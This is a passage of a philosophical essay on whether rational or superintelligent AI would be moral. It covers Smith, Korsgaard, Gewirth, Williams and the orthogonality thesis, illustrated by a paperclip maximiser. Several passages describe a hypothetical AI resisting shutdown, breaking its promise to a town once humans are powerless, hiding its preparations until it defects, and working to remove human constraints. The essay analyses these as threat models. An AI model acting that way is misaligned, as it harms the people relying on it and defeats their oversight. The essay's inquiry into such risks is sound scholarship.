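Step 1 implies that if honesty towards suppliers is right, a fully rational AI would want suppliers to be treated honestly. But if step 3 is false, there may be nothing that all rational agents want, and in that case no act is right.

Making desires more unified can change them a good deal. Suppose a woman wants to help her neighbour, her cousin and a man she met on a train. She may come to want to help people in need generally, because this makes sense of what she already wanted, and her new desire will also cover people she has never met.

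Nobody has proved that all rational agents would converge. Smith's evidence is that moral argument has often produced agreement, for example about slavery, and that we can often explain the remaining disagreements, for instance by one side's deference to religious authority. But the people who argued about slavery already shared many desires. A paperclip maximiser may share none of them, and because it has only one desire, its desires are already fully unified. Smith's process could therefore change the woman's desires, but it seems to leave the paperclip maximiser's unchanged.

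Sharon Street calls agents like this "ideally coherent eccentrics". Another example is Allan Gibbard's version of the emperor Caligula, who wants to maximise suffering and whose beliefs and desires are perfectly consistent. If such a Caligula is possible, step 3 is false. Smith could reply that we only think we can imagine him, and that full reflection would change what he wants. That may be true of any human being, but we would need to know what in Caligula's own desires would lead him to change.

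In later work, Smith tried to supply this. An ideal agent has to find out what the world is like and satisfy its desires over time, so it depends on its later self not to believe whatever is comforting, for example. Smith argues that an ideal agent must want to support its own use of these abilities and not interfere with it, and that it would be arbitrary to care about them only in itself. The claim about its own future is fairly plausible. But a paperclip maximiser has an obvious reason to care only about its own abilities, since other agents' abilities mostly don't produce paperclips.

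### Korsgaard: what acting commits an agent to

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), argues that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing other people. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reflective agent doesn't simply act on its strongest desire. It asks whether the desire gives it a reason.
2. It answers by relying on some conception of itself, such as a parent, a friend or an honest trader.
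3. It needs such a conception only because it is a reflective agent and can't act without reasons. So if it takes any of its reasons seriously, it must value being a reflective agent.
4. Reasons are not private. If my reflective agency gives me reasons, yours gives me reasons too.
5. So anyone who acts for reasons must value reflective agency in everyone.

On this view, an AI purchasing agent that deceives a supplier treats the supplier's ability to make decisions as an obstacle, even though the agent relies on the value of its own ability to make decisions.

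Gibbard used his Caligula against Korsgaard. Caligula's best option is to accept the first three steps of her argument and reject the fourth. He can value his own agency because it lets him cause suffering, and value other people's only as something to frustrate. Korsgaard defends the fourth step by comparing reasons to the meanings of words, which no speaker can fix privately. She argues that if you cry out that I am hurting you, I can't hear this as mere noise, and that in understanding you I acknowledge a reason to stop. This describes most people well, but understanding what someone means doesn't require caring about it. A buyer can understand exactly what a supplier means by "that price would ruin me" and take it as a sign that the price is almost as low as it will go.

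### Enoch's shmagent

Korsgaard's view is a form of constitutivism, which derives norms from what it takes to be an agent. A chess player who isn't trying to checkmate her opponent isn't really playing, so the aim of checkmate sets a standard for every player's moves. Constitutivists hope to show that acting has a built-in aim of this kind. Korsgaard thinks the aim is self-constitution, or making oneself into a unified agent, while David Velleman thinks it is intelligibility, or doing what makes sense to oneself.

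David Enoch objected in 2006 that this would not settle what anyone should do. The best move on the board gives a player no reason to stay in a building that is about to collapse, because whether she should be playing is a separate question. Enoch imagines someone who treats agency the same way and grants that agents must aim at self-constitution, but says, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", meaning something very like an agent but without that aim. It seems that constitutivists must give the shmagent a reason to be an agent that doesn't come from the rules of agency.

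Constitutivists usually answer that a shmagent can't ask for a reason to be an agent without exercising the agency he claims not to care about. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that agency differs from chess in two ways: people exercise agency whenever they take up any other activity, and also when they ask whether they have reason to be agents. A chess player can stop playing while she decides whether to continue, but deciding whether to reason already requires reasoning.

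Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks it is misleading to call agency inescapable, because we escape it whenever we fall asleep. In his view, whether the question "Why be an agent?" can be answered depends on who is asking. An agent, such as a soldier considering throwing himself on a grenade, can use the norms of agency to decide whether to go on being one, and those norms may even call for the sacrifice. If a nonagent "asks", there is no question to answer, because only something that can act for reasons has reasons. Squirrels, for example, do many things, but Silverstein thinks it makes no sense to ask what reasons they have.

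This is a good reply if the aim is to explain why reasons bind agents, but it offers little protection against machines. Ferrero allows that some beings could be wholly indifferent to the standards of agency. Silverstein says that a shmagent would at best resemble what Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them it acts on. A machine might be a wanton and still plan better than any human being. It could then turn us into paperclips even though it would have no reason to, in the constitutivist's sense of "reason".

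If the machine does count as an agent, because it asks for reasons and gives them, we need to know what the norms of agency require. Ferrero and Silverstein both set that question aside. Velleman's norm doesn't obviously require kindness, since a paperclip maximiser's decision to buy wire makes sense given its goal. A richer norm could require kindness, but it would be less clear that every agent must accept that norm.

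Constitutivists must also allow that agents can violate the norms that bind them. If an agent had to comply with morality in order to act at all, a murderer would not be acting, and nobody could blame him. So even if Korsgaard is right that acting commits a machine to valuing people, it doesn't ensure that the machine will value them. A fully rational machine would, but a powerful machine that isn't fully rational might not.

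### Gewirth: from purposes to rights

Alan Gewirth offered a more explicit derivation in *Reason and Morality* (1978). It takes the point of view of any agent who acts for a purpose:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I can't act for any purpose without freedom and well-being, meaning control over what I do and the basic conditions that make action possible.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
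4. So I must hold that I have a right to them, which implies that other agents ought not to interfere with them.
5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that all agents with purposes have the same right.

Gewirth called the resulting rule the principle of generic consistency. He thought that anyone who violates it contradicts herself, because she denies others what she must claim for herself on grounds that apply equally to them.

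Gewirth's argument is attractive for AI safety because it assumes little about what the agent wants. In *Bounding the Impact of AGI* (2014), András Kornai proposed using it to restrain artificial general intelligence, which would be at least as able as humans to act for purposes and reason about consequences. If the argument is conclusive, such a machine would have to accept that humans have rights to freedom and well-being, even if its designers had never mentioned those rights. Kornai's proposal depends on a formal demonstration that the argument works.

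Critics mostly attack the fourth step, which goes from what I need to what I have a right to. A chess player needs her queen and tries to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. Gewirth would answer that she can do without her queen, whereas no agent can do without freedom and well-being. If I deny that others ought to leave me these things, I accept that they may take them away, which conflicts with my judgment that I must have them.

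But the conflict arises only if "must" and "may" appeal to the same standard. A paperclip maximiser can judge that it must stay switched on, given what it wants, and also that this gives us no reason to leave it on. It will resist if we try to switch it off, but it needn't think we are doing anything wrong. Since it has claimed no right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant us one.

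In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller translated Gewirth's argument into a logic of obligation and checked it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies proofs. The program confirmed that the conclusion follows from their premises, some of which Gewirth had left implicit. But one of these premises moves from what is necessarily good for the agent to what ought to be the case, which is roughly the step that critics reject. A paperclip maximiser could agree that the proof is valid and still reject that premise.

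### Can an aim be irrational in itself?

All three arguments try to derive moral concern from something more minimal, such as coherence or agency. A rationalist could instead say that some aims are irrational in themselves, however coherent the agent. Derek Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He knows that it will hurt just as much and that he will be the one in pain, and he has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

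Most people find this irrational, but the reason matters. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes Street's version of the case, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so to carry out her plan she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. On this reading, her problem is incoherence over time. Petersen points out that even Bostrom should find this incoherence instrumentally irrational, since he thinks agents normally have reason to keep their final goals from changing, and Hortense's seem to change twice a week.

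Street also describes a coherent version, in which a man undergoes a psychological change every Tuesday and feels pain without being troubled by it. Petersen accepts that this man is rational, but says we can now see him as always avoiding the distress that pain normally causes, so Tuesdays are not an exception. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objects that if the man's preferences change at midnight, it becomes hard to tell whether we are reacting to his indifference or to the conflict between his earlier and later selves.

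Suppose a hospital's scheduling system minimises patients' pain on every day except Tuesday, because somebody left Tuesdays out of its scoring rule. It books the most painful procedures for Tuesdays, and its aim doesn't change when Tuesday comes. The system is coherent over time and makes no factual mistakes. If it is irrational, that can only be because its aim draws a distinction between days that doesn't matter.

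Parfit would say that this is enough to make the system irrational, and he may be right. But calling it irrational in this sense doesn't imply that it is worse at prediction or planning. Bostrom makes this reply about the man in Parfit's example, who could choose means impeccably, and so be highly intelligent, while lacking some sensitivity to objective reasons.

One critic of the orthogonality thesis nevertheless applies Parfit's case to AI. If the man were fully rational, the critic argues, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is. Likewise, a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and it would change its goals. The argument assumes that there are moral truths and that a general reasoner could discover them, as it could mathematical truths. We evolved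 to reproduce, yet we worked out that indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational. On this view, being able to imagine a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips doesn't show that a superintelligence would be like that, since we can also imagine a brilliant creationist and still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. The critic puts the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50%.

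The comparison with the creationist seems weak. A machine that denied evolution would make bad predictions about drug-resistant bacteria, so improving its predictions would tend to correct the error. The scheduling system makes no bad predictions, and a paperclip maximiser need not make any either. Parfit's case is also a poor model for such a correction, because he stipulates that the man already knows everything relevant about pain and calendars. More intelligence would help only if it included the ability to recognise which aims are worth having, and the argument was supposed to show that it does.

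If Hortense's fault is incoherence, an intelligent machine would have good reason to avoid it, but a paperclip maximiser with a stable goal doesn't have that fault. If her fault is instead that her aim is arbitrary, a paperclip maximiser may well share it, but we have no reason yet to expect intelligence to remove it.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think that people who warn about superintelligence rely on a similar ambiguity. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think that the first premise is true only of general intelligence like ours, but greater, because a machine would need that to escape our control, and that the second, the orthogonality thesis, is true only of instrumental intelligence,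 which serves whatever goal it has. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess program that never thinks beyond the board threatens nobody. It becomes dangerous only if it can think more widely and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it wouldn't then also question the goal of winning.

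An AI that considers a wider range of things in order to achieve its goal might keep widening that range. But a general can be very good at considering everything that would help her win a war without ever asking whether the war is just. Similarly, a machine that looks for everything relevant to winning has a reason to consider its power supply, but it has no such reason to consider whether winning matters, unless the answer would help it win.

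Häggström answers that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, and he can't think of any kind of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He also distinguishes two ways in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. A superintelligence can consider any proposition that we can, such as that keeping promises is better than breaking them, but it won't necessarily accept the proposition. Intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. To a machine that cares only about winning at Go, Häggström says, "better" means "leads to more wins", so the claim about promises is false.

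This last move is doubtful. If the machine uses "better" to mean whatever wins more games, it is talking about something else, so it isn't denying what we say about promises. Häggström doesn't need the move, since an externalist can say that the machine accepts our claim in our sense without being moved by it.

Müller and Cannon consider this repair themselves. They grant that an AI might see that its goals are wrong and lack the motivation to change them, but say that this assumption needs a defence. They also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous. But a machine without moral motivation can still have other motivations, such as the purchasing agent's strong motivation to get low prices.

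The charge of invalidity therefore seems too strong. Someone who worries about AI can use "intelligence" in the general sense throughout and claim only that a generally intelligent machine could have a dangerous goal and keep it after reflection. Müller and Cannon reply that humans revise their goals, which is true, but humans start with many conflicting goals. Müller and Cannon are right, though, that this version of the claim needs an argument, and that defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals doesn't provide one.

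The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. His reply is fair as a point about definitions, but it doesn't show which of the two machines engineers are more likely to build.

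### Petersen: would a machine have to learn ethics to learn its goal?

Petersen thinks programmers could end up with a machine that revises its goals, because "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left to use it. A machine with a complex goal would have to learn what the goal is. But a machine that learns needs a standard of success, and that standard looks like its real final goal, as in Häggström's reply to Lindenfors. Without a standard, the machine changes its goal arbitrarily and learns nothing.

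Petersen's way out is to make coherence the standard. Coherence is substantial enough to guide a choice between goals but too formal to be a goal itself. From there he argues in steps:

1. A coherent agent treats its future selves' pursuit of its goals as its own.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a distinct descendant with the same goals.
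3. The connection also runs backwards, so the machine should treat its designers' intentions as part of what fixes its goal. People want paperclips they can use, so it should make useful ones.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people.
5. So the machine will look for goals that cohere with everyone's, and this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

A machine's uncertainty about what its goal means would not by itself protect us. Suppose the machine gives a 70% probability to "usable paperclips" and 30% to "any bent wire". One plan makes 1,000 usable clips and leaves us alone. Another kills us and makes 10,000 useless scraps of wire. If the machine scores each plan by its expected number of paperclips, the first gets 1,000, since usable clips count under both meanings, and the second gets 3,000. It would spare us only if it were more than 90% sure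 that we meant usable ones. Petersen's argument therefore requires the machine to work out which meaning is right, not just weigh them by probability.

The third step is the least convincing. A daughter may fully understand why her parents raised her to take over the family shop and still decide to become a dentist, without making her plans any less coherent. A machine could likewise use its designers' intentions as evidence of what they wanted without adopting those intentions as its own.

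Even if a fully rational AI took everyone's goals into account, it would need to decide how much weight to give each. If there are no sharp lines between agents, it is unclear how to count them. A machine that gave every copy of itself a vote could outvote humanity by making more copies.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, since every step of his argument has to hold. (If five independent steps each had a 79% chance of being right, there would be about a 31% chance that all five were.) He also admits that the argument doesn't cover a machine whose goal is simple enough to program. He thinks we would still be in serious trouble if engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, and if such a goal were enough to produce a superintelligence.

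## Does an AI with bad goals have any reason to be moral?

Even if a paperclip maximiser can be perfectly coherent, it might still have a reason to treat people well that it ignores. A "reason" here is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivates anyone. Suppose the maximiser has promised a town ten years of electricity in return for iron ore. Once it has the ore, does it have any reason to keep supplying the electricity?

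Bernard Williams's answer, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), is that this depends on what the agent already cares about.

### What an agent could reach by deliberating

Williams (1995) states the thesis most clearly in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*. In his view, an agent has a reason to do something only if it could conclude "by a sound deliberative route" from the motivations it already has that it should do that thing. Reasons that meet this condition are internal. External reasons would apply to an agent whatever its motivations, and Williams thinks there are none.

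The word "sound" matters because an agent can be wrong about what reasons it has. In Williams's best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. His desire and belief would explain why he mixed the petrol with tonic and drank it, but it is odd to say that he has a reason to drink it. Williams says that he only thinks he has one. An agent can also have a reason it doesn't know about. If the maximiser wrongly believes that the town could never trace a power cut to it, it has overlooked a reason to keep the power on.

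For Williams, deliberation includes more than finding means to ends. People also work out how to fit several aims together, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, and settle what would count as, say, an entertaining evening. Imagining an outcome vividly can give them a new desire or remove an old one. Their motivations include loyalties and unselfish projects as well as appetites. So we can rarely be sure that a person has no internal reason to be kind. When a man insists that he has no interest in his health, we may still tell him that he has a reason to take his medicine, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

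We can't give the maximiser the same benefit of the doubt. It has only one aim, so it has nothing to combine or weigh. Imagining a family freezing in the dark gives it no new desire, because the family's suffering has no bearing on that aim.

### Keeping a promise to the town

As long as the maximiser needs people, it still has internal reasons to keep its promise. The table gives illustrative figures, in millions of paperclips, for keeping the promise for one year and for breaking it.

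| Effect of keeping the promise | While it needs humans | Once it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The town sells it more ore | +5 | 0 |
| Other towns go on trading with it | +3 | 0 |
| It avoids a 10% risk of losing a factory worth 40 | +4 | 0 |
| It gives up the electricity | −2 | −2 |
| Total | +10 | −2 |

In the first column, the maximiser keeps its word. Once it has its own mines, has no use for trade and can stop anyone from touching its factories, the values in the first three rows fall to zero. Only the cost of the electricity remains, so the maximiser cuts the town off.

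Some of these reasons might last longer than the humans expect. Spending 2 million to protect a factory worth 40 million is worthwhile if the risk of losing it is above 5%, so the maximiser would keep the promise as long as it estimated the risk to be above that level. Other powerful AIs might also refuse to deal with a machine that breaks its word. But all these reasons are about making paperclips, and they would equally favour keeping a promise to a gang to poison the town's water if the gang could retaliate. Worsnip makes the general point in *Immorality and Irrationality* that when breaking a promise is both immoral and sure to bring damaging retaliation, it is irrational, but the irrationality has nothing to do with the immorality.

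The only considerations left for keeping the power on are that the maximiser promised to and that people will freeze if it doesn't. Williams has to say that neither gives the maximiser any reason to do so.

### Owen Wingrave and the argument from explanation

Williams takes his example of a supposed external reason from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. The family would not take back their claim even if they learned that nothing Owen cares about could lead him to enlist, so they must mean that he has an external reason.

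Williams argues that no such claim is true. In outline:

1. If something is a reason for an agent to act, the agent could act for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain the act.
2. Nothing explains an intentional act except something that motivates the agent.
3. An external reason is supposed to hold whatever motivates the agent, so its existence can't explain the act by itself. At most, the agent's coming to believe in it could.
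4. A defender of external reasons wants this belief to be correct, and so has to say that Owen would acquire it, and the motivation that comes with it, if he deliberated rationally, whatever he wanted before.
5. Deliberation has to start from some motivation. If one of Owen's motivations leads to enlisting, the reason was internal all along. If none does, he can't get there by deliberating.

One reply is that every rational agent is disposed to do whatever it believes it has reason to do, so Owen could deliberate from that disposition. Williams answers that this still doesn't explain what Owen would be believing when he believed that he had a reason. He concludes that the family could fairly call Owen many things, but that calling him irrational is "bluff". We can similarly call the maximiser cruel, and Williams's objection applies only if we add that it is overlooking a reason.

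Owen is a convenient example because most readers sympathize with him. If he instead hated everything about repaying a poor friend who had lent him money, many would say he had a reason to repay it, and they would be less willing to withdraw that claim when he said he didn't want to.

Philosophers disagree about how the argument works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), on the standard reading Williams relies on the Humean theory of motivation, so anyone who thinks that beliefs can motivate by themselves can reject the argument. Stephen Finlay defends a newer reading in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, on which Williams grants that believing in an external reason could move Owen, and asks what could make that belief true. Finlay takes Williams to hold that believing a fact is a reason for you to act is the same as believing that the fact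 explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. The family's military tradition would not explain anything Owen did after sound deliberation, so it isn't a reason for him.

This version doesn't need the Humean theory, but it depends on that account of what "reason" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a reason might instead explain why an act is good to do. People would freeze without power, which explains why it would be good to keep the power on, even if it could never explain anything the maximiser does.

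### Korsgaard: what can reason do?

Christine Korsgaard replied to Williams in 1986, and Russell sets out her argument in detail in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. Korsgaard agrees that a reason must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as they are rational. People in a rage or in deep grief sometimes fail to take an obvious means to something they want, but they still have a reason to take it. So we can't infer that someone has no reason to do something just because she is indifferent to it.

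Williams can accept this, because his thesis is about what an agent could conclude by deliberating well, not what moves it now. Korsgaard's main point is that we can't say where good deliberation would lead until we know what the principles of practical reason are. If one of them requires agents to keep their promises, any rational agent can be moved by the thought that it promised, and this capacity is part of its motivations. The maximiser's promise would then give it an internal reason. Williams's thesis excludes this only if we have shown that practical reason includes no such principle.

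That seems right, and it means that Williams's thesis settles much less than it appears to. But Korsgaard's reply doesn't show that there is such a principle either. Russell adds that Korsgaard doesn't explain how a reason moves a rational person. She expects us to find out what interfered, such as illness or grief, when a reason fails to move someone, but she thinks that when it succeeds, the person's being rational is explanation enough. Russell compares this to fire, where we can ask how a flame sets a dry log alight as well as why a damp one failed to catch.

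The omission matters more for a machine than for a person, because an engineer who wants the maximiser to respond to its promises has to build or train something that makes it respond. She can't work out what that is from the claim that responding is rational.

### McDowell: reasons one has to be converted to see

In *Might there be external reasons?*, John McDowell rejects the fourth step of Williams's argument. Williams assumes that if Owen comes to see a reason correctly, he must have deliberated correctly. McDowell thinks he might instead come to see it through something like a conversion. A man who hears jazz as noise may come to love it after a year of living with a musician. Nobody argued him into it, and he couldn't have reasoned his way to it from what he liked before, yet he may now hear something that was there all along. Similarly, someone brought up badly may have reasons that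 he can't see and couldn't be led to by any argument from his present concerns. McDowell can hold this without calling him irrational.

On McDowell's view, roughly, people have reason to do what a fully virtuous person would be moved to do. Williams answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people who are less than fully virtuous have reasons that virtuous people lack. For example, a gambler has a reason to leave his bank card at home, but a man with no urge to gamble doesn't. McDowell could avoid this difficulty by asking what a virtuous person would want the gambler to do, which is how Michael Smith deals with similar cases.

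A more serious problem is that people can be converted to almost anything. Williams imagines Owen's family talking so movingly that Owen ends up wanting to enlist and believing that he should. His conversion isn't evidence for or against his having had a reason to enlist, so it can't show whether he has recognized a reason or merely lost his judgment.

Developers could retrain a paperclip maximiser until it kept promises for their own sake, and McDowell could say that it now saw a reason it had previously failed to see. But the same method could turn a machine that kept its promises into one that cared only about paperclips, so the developers would have to know beforehand which change was an improvement.

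### Parfit and Scanlon: reasons without desires

Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon reject Williams's thesis. They hold that a reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, and that whether it counts doesn't normally depend on what the agent wants. On their view, the fact that people will freeze without power is a reason for the maximiser to keep it on, just as it is for anyone else.

Scanlon also thinks Williams has the relation between desires and reasons backwards. In one common sense, to want something is to have one's attention drawn to considerations that seem to be reasons for it. A woman who wants to go swimming keeps thinking of how cool the water will be, and that coolness, rather than her desire, gives her any reason she has to go. This would explain why some desires, such as the desire to drink a saucer of mud, seem to give no reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,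 which mentions this example, notes that such cases don't refute Williams, because he says that every reason depends on a motivation, not that every motivation supplies a reason.

Cases in which someone seems to have a reason without the motivation are more damaging to Williams's view, and they needn't involve morality. In one, a person will travel to Israel in six months and will regret not knowing any Hebrew, but he doesn't care now about that future regret. He still seems to have a reason to start learning today. Parfit likewise thinks everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even if they have no present desire to. A defender of Williams has to say either that some present motivation would lead these people to the right conclusion, or that they have no reason, which is hard to accept about agony.

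Parfit and Scanlon can answer the argument from explanation by weakening its first step. They can say that a reason need only be able to explain the acts of agents who recognise it, and that the maximiser doesn't. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero examines several newer arguments for Williams's side, including one that ties reasons to good deliberation, and finds none of them sufficient.

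But if reasons don't depend on motivations, it is less clear how to check claims about reasons. Owen's family can say that their tradition simply counts in favour of enlisting. Parfit and Scanlon would have to reply that it counts for little or nothing, by arguing about whether military honour is worth anything. People do manage to have ordinary arguments about value like this one, but such an argument probably wouldn't get far with a machine that values only paperclips.

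### Schroeder and Markovits: moral reasons from motivations

Mark Schroeder and Julia Markovits both accept that reasons depend on an agent's psychology, but they try to show that agents still have moral reasons. Schroeder starts from a case that favours Williams's view, described in Lord and Plunkett's *Reasons internalism* (2017). Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. If desires explain this difference, then on a simple theory they would explain all reasons.

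Schroeder suggests that an act might serve every possible desire to some extent, so that everyone would have a reason to do it, whatever they wanted. For example, nearly any aim is easier to achieve with true beliefs, so nearly everyone has some reason to seek them. Moral reasons might apply just as widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this unlikely and gives counterexamples. One is a promise to people who are powerless to retaliate, and the maximiser is in this situation in the second column of the table.

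Schroeder holds that an act need only promote a desire slightly to give the agent a reason, and he denies that the weight of the reason depends on how much the act promotes the desire. He could therefore reply that there might always be a tiny chance that keeping the promise would lead to more paperclips. But cutting the town off has a much better chance of doing so, and it is hard to see why the reason to keep the promise should be the weightier one. Even if it were, it would be a reason to keep the power on for the sake of paperclips.

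Markovits argues that consistency requires anyone who has ends to think that other people matter. If I think my ends are worth pursuing because they matter to me, I must think that I matter. Since nothing relevant distinguishes me from other people who have ends, I must think that they matter too. This might persuade a human egoist who thinks his projects are important because they are his. But the maximiser never assumes that it matters, so the argument doesn't apply to it, just as Gewirth's didn't.

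### Having a reason, being irrational and being moved

Williams says it is bluff to call Owen irrational, and takes this to count against external reasons. Philippa Foot argued similarly in 1972 that a man who sees no reason to be moral can be convicted "of villainy but not of inconsistency", and concluded that morality doesn't necessarily give everyone reasons. Worsnip thinks such arguments confuse structural irrationality (incoherence among one's attitudes) with substantive irrationality (failing to respond to one's reasons). Foot shows that the villain need not be structurally irrational, but he may still have a reason to be moral, because people can ignore a reason without being incoherent.

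Worsnip himself holds that gross immorality is always substantively irrational, except where the agent is blamelessly ignorant, but not always structurally irrational. Someone who eats fish that she couldn't have known was contaminated has not been irrational, although the contamination was a decisive reason not to eat it. The maximiser knows that the town will freeze, so ignorance of the facts does not excuse it.

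So there are three separate questions about the maximiser once it no longer needs humans. The table gives the answers that each theory supports.

| Theory | Does it have a reason to keep its promise? | Is it irrational to ignore it? | Would it be moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | No | No | No |
| Korsgaard | Yes, if practical reason requires keeping promises | Yes | Only so far as it is rational |
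| McDowell | Yes | Not necessarily | Only after something like a conversion |
| Parfit | Yes | Yes, though it may be coherent | Not by its present aim |
| Scanlon | Yes | Only if it judges that it has the reason | Not by its present aim |
| Schroeder | Perhaps a slight one, through its desire for paperclips | Not necessarily | Only by the effect on paperclips |
| Markovits | Yes, if having ends commits it to valuing people | Yes, on the same condition | Only so far as it is rational |

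The theories disagree in the second column, but in the last column none of them predicts that the maximiser, as it is, will keep the lights on for the town's sake. Someone can therefore fear such a machine while accepting that it has moral reasons, and showing that it has them would not by itself make anyone safer. Those reasons might also be weak. Lord and Plunkett distinguish the view that moral reasons always count for something from the stronger view that a decisive moral reason is always decisive overall. The maximiser could accept the first view and still conclude that it has more reason overall to make paperclips.

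### Reasoning, bargaining and constraining

Internal reasons are still worth knowing about, because they show what an argument could achieve. We reason with an agent by pointing out something it would care about, given what it already wants. The town's engineers could influence the maximiser by showing it that a sudden power cut would burn out its own transformers, but not by telling it that people would suffer. Lord and Plunkett describe Kate Manne's argument that advice which ignores the recipient's psychology turns into browbeating or manipulation. Browbeating a paperclip maximiser needn't worry anyone, but it wouldn't change what the maximiser does.

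Bargaining changes the facts so that keeping the promise serves the agent's goal. The town bargained badly because it handed over all the ore at the start. If it had sent a tenth of the ore each year in return for that year's electricity, the maximiser would have had a reason to keep supplying power for as long as it needed the ore. But it would also have had a reason to escape the bargain. Keeping the promise means making 2 million fewer paperclips a year, so the maximiser would benefit from finding its own ore, making its factories safe from the town, and hiding both until it is ready to stop supplying power. The humans should therefore expect to see no change in its behaviour before it breaks the promise.

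Constraints work even on an agent that has no reason to cooperate. The town could keep the only switch to the maximiser's power supply, or never connect the maximiser to machines that could dig a mine. Constraints don't depend on which theory of reasons is true, but the maximiser has an internal reason to remove any constraint that reduces its paperclip output, so they have to withstand a capable opponent's attempts to remove them. Retraining replaces the agent's motivations, whereas reasoning and bargaining work on the motivations it already has. Doing this to a person would usually be a serious wrong, but with the maximiser it may be the only way to produce an agent that keeps its promises because it made them.

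Only Korsgaard's and Markovits's theories would make a practical difference. If either is right, and the maximiser is rational in the relevant sense and willing to listen, someone might persuade it by argument to be honest. If Parfit or Scanlon is right, the town has a better complaint against the maximiser but no additional way to influence it.

### What blaming it would mean

We usually blame people as if they had a reason to act differently, so Williams has to explain why it makes sense to blame someone who had no internal reason to. He answers that blaming people can give them that reason. Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, quotes his explanation that most of us want the respect of people we respect, so learning that they expect something of us gives us a reason to do it, even if we had none before. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, also uses this interest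 in other people's respect to explain how blame can be effective. The maximiser wants respect only when it helps it get ore.

Bagley thinks blame of this kind is still too close to a threat, and contrasts two examples. In the film *The Big Lebowski*, Walter smashes up a car to teach a teenager not to steal from him. He wants the boy to see that the theft was a bad idea, and fear of Walter is a good enough reason. In E. M. Forster's *Howards End*, Henry, who once kept a mistress, won't let his wife's sister sleep in his house because she has had a lover. His wife Margaret is furious, and wants him to recognise that he has done what he condemns, not just give in to appease her.

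Blame like Walter's would work on the maximiser as one more term in the bargain, while people could still damage its factories. Blame like Margaret's would be out of place. Bagley argues that it makes sense to address such blame to someone only if he could come to see the point by deliberating from his own values. The sensible responses to a "hard case", someone who couldn't, are contempt or withdrawal. The townspeople could still express their outrage to each other and blame whoever built the machine.

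Bagley also thinks Margaret's kind of blame would be too hostile for someone who would obviously see the point once he calmed down and thought about it. It suits people whose values leave the matter open, so that they could reasonably go either way and being confronted might affect which. An AI could be like that. Suppose the purchasing agent gives honesty some weight, but its training hasn't settled how much when a lie would save a great deal of money. A supplier who angrily tells it what its lie did to him might then give it something to deliberate about.

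## Should an AI aim at what is right as such, or at the things that make acts right?

Suppose two purchasing agents each turn down a cheap deal that they could get only by deceiving a supplier. The first refuses because the supplier would lose money he needs. The second gives no weight to the supplier himself, but refuses because it has concluded that deceiving him would be wrong and it wants to avoid doing wrong. The first agent has de re moral motivation, because it wants the particular things that are in fact right. The second has de dicto moral motivation, because it wants to do what is right as such.

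We could say of either agent that it wants to do what is right, so the two are easy to confuse. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, borrows James Dreier's sentence "Kalista desires to do what is right". If Kalista's desires are de re, she wants to help this friend and keep that promise, and she may never think about rightness. She can have the de dicto desire without any idea of what is right, and it would lead her to want to beat up homeless people if she decided that was right.

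### Smith's fetishism argument

Michael Smith used this distinction against externalism in *The Moral Problem*. He imagines a committed libertarian voter who loses an argument with a friend and concludes that libertarian values are fundamentally mistaken. In outline:

1. When good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. The voter now wants to vote for the social democrats.
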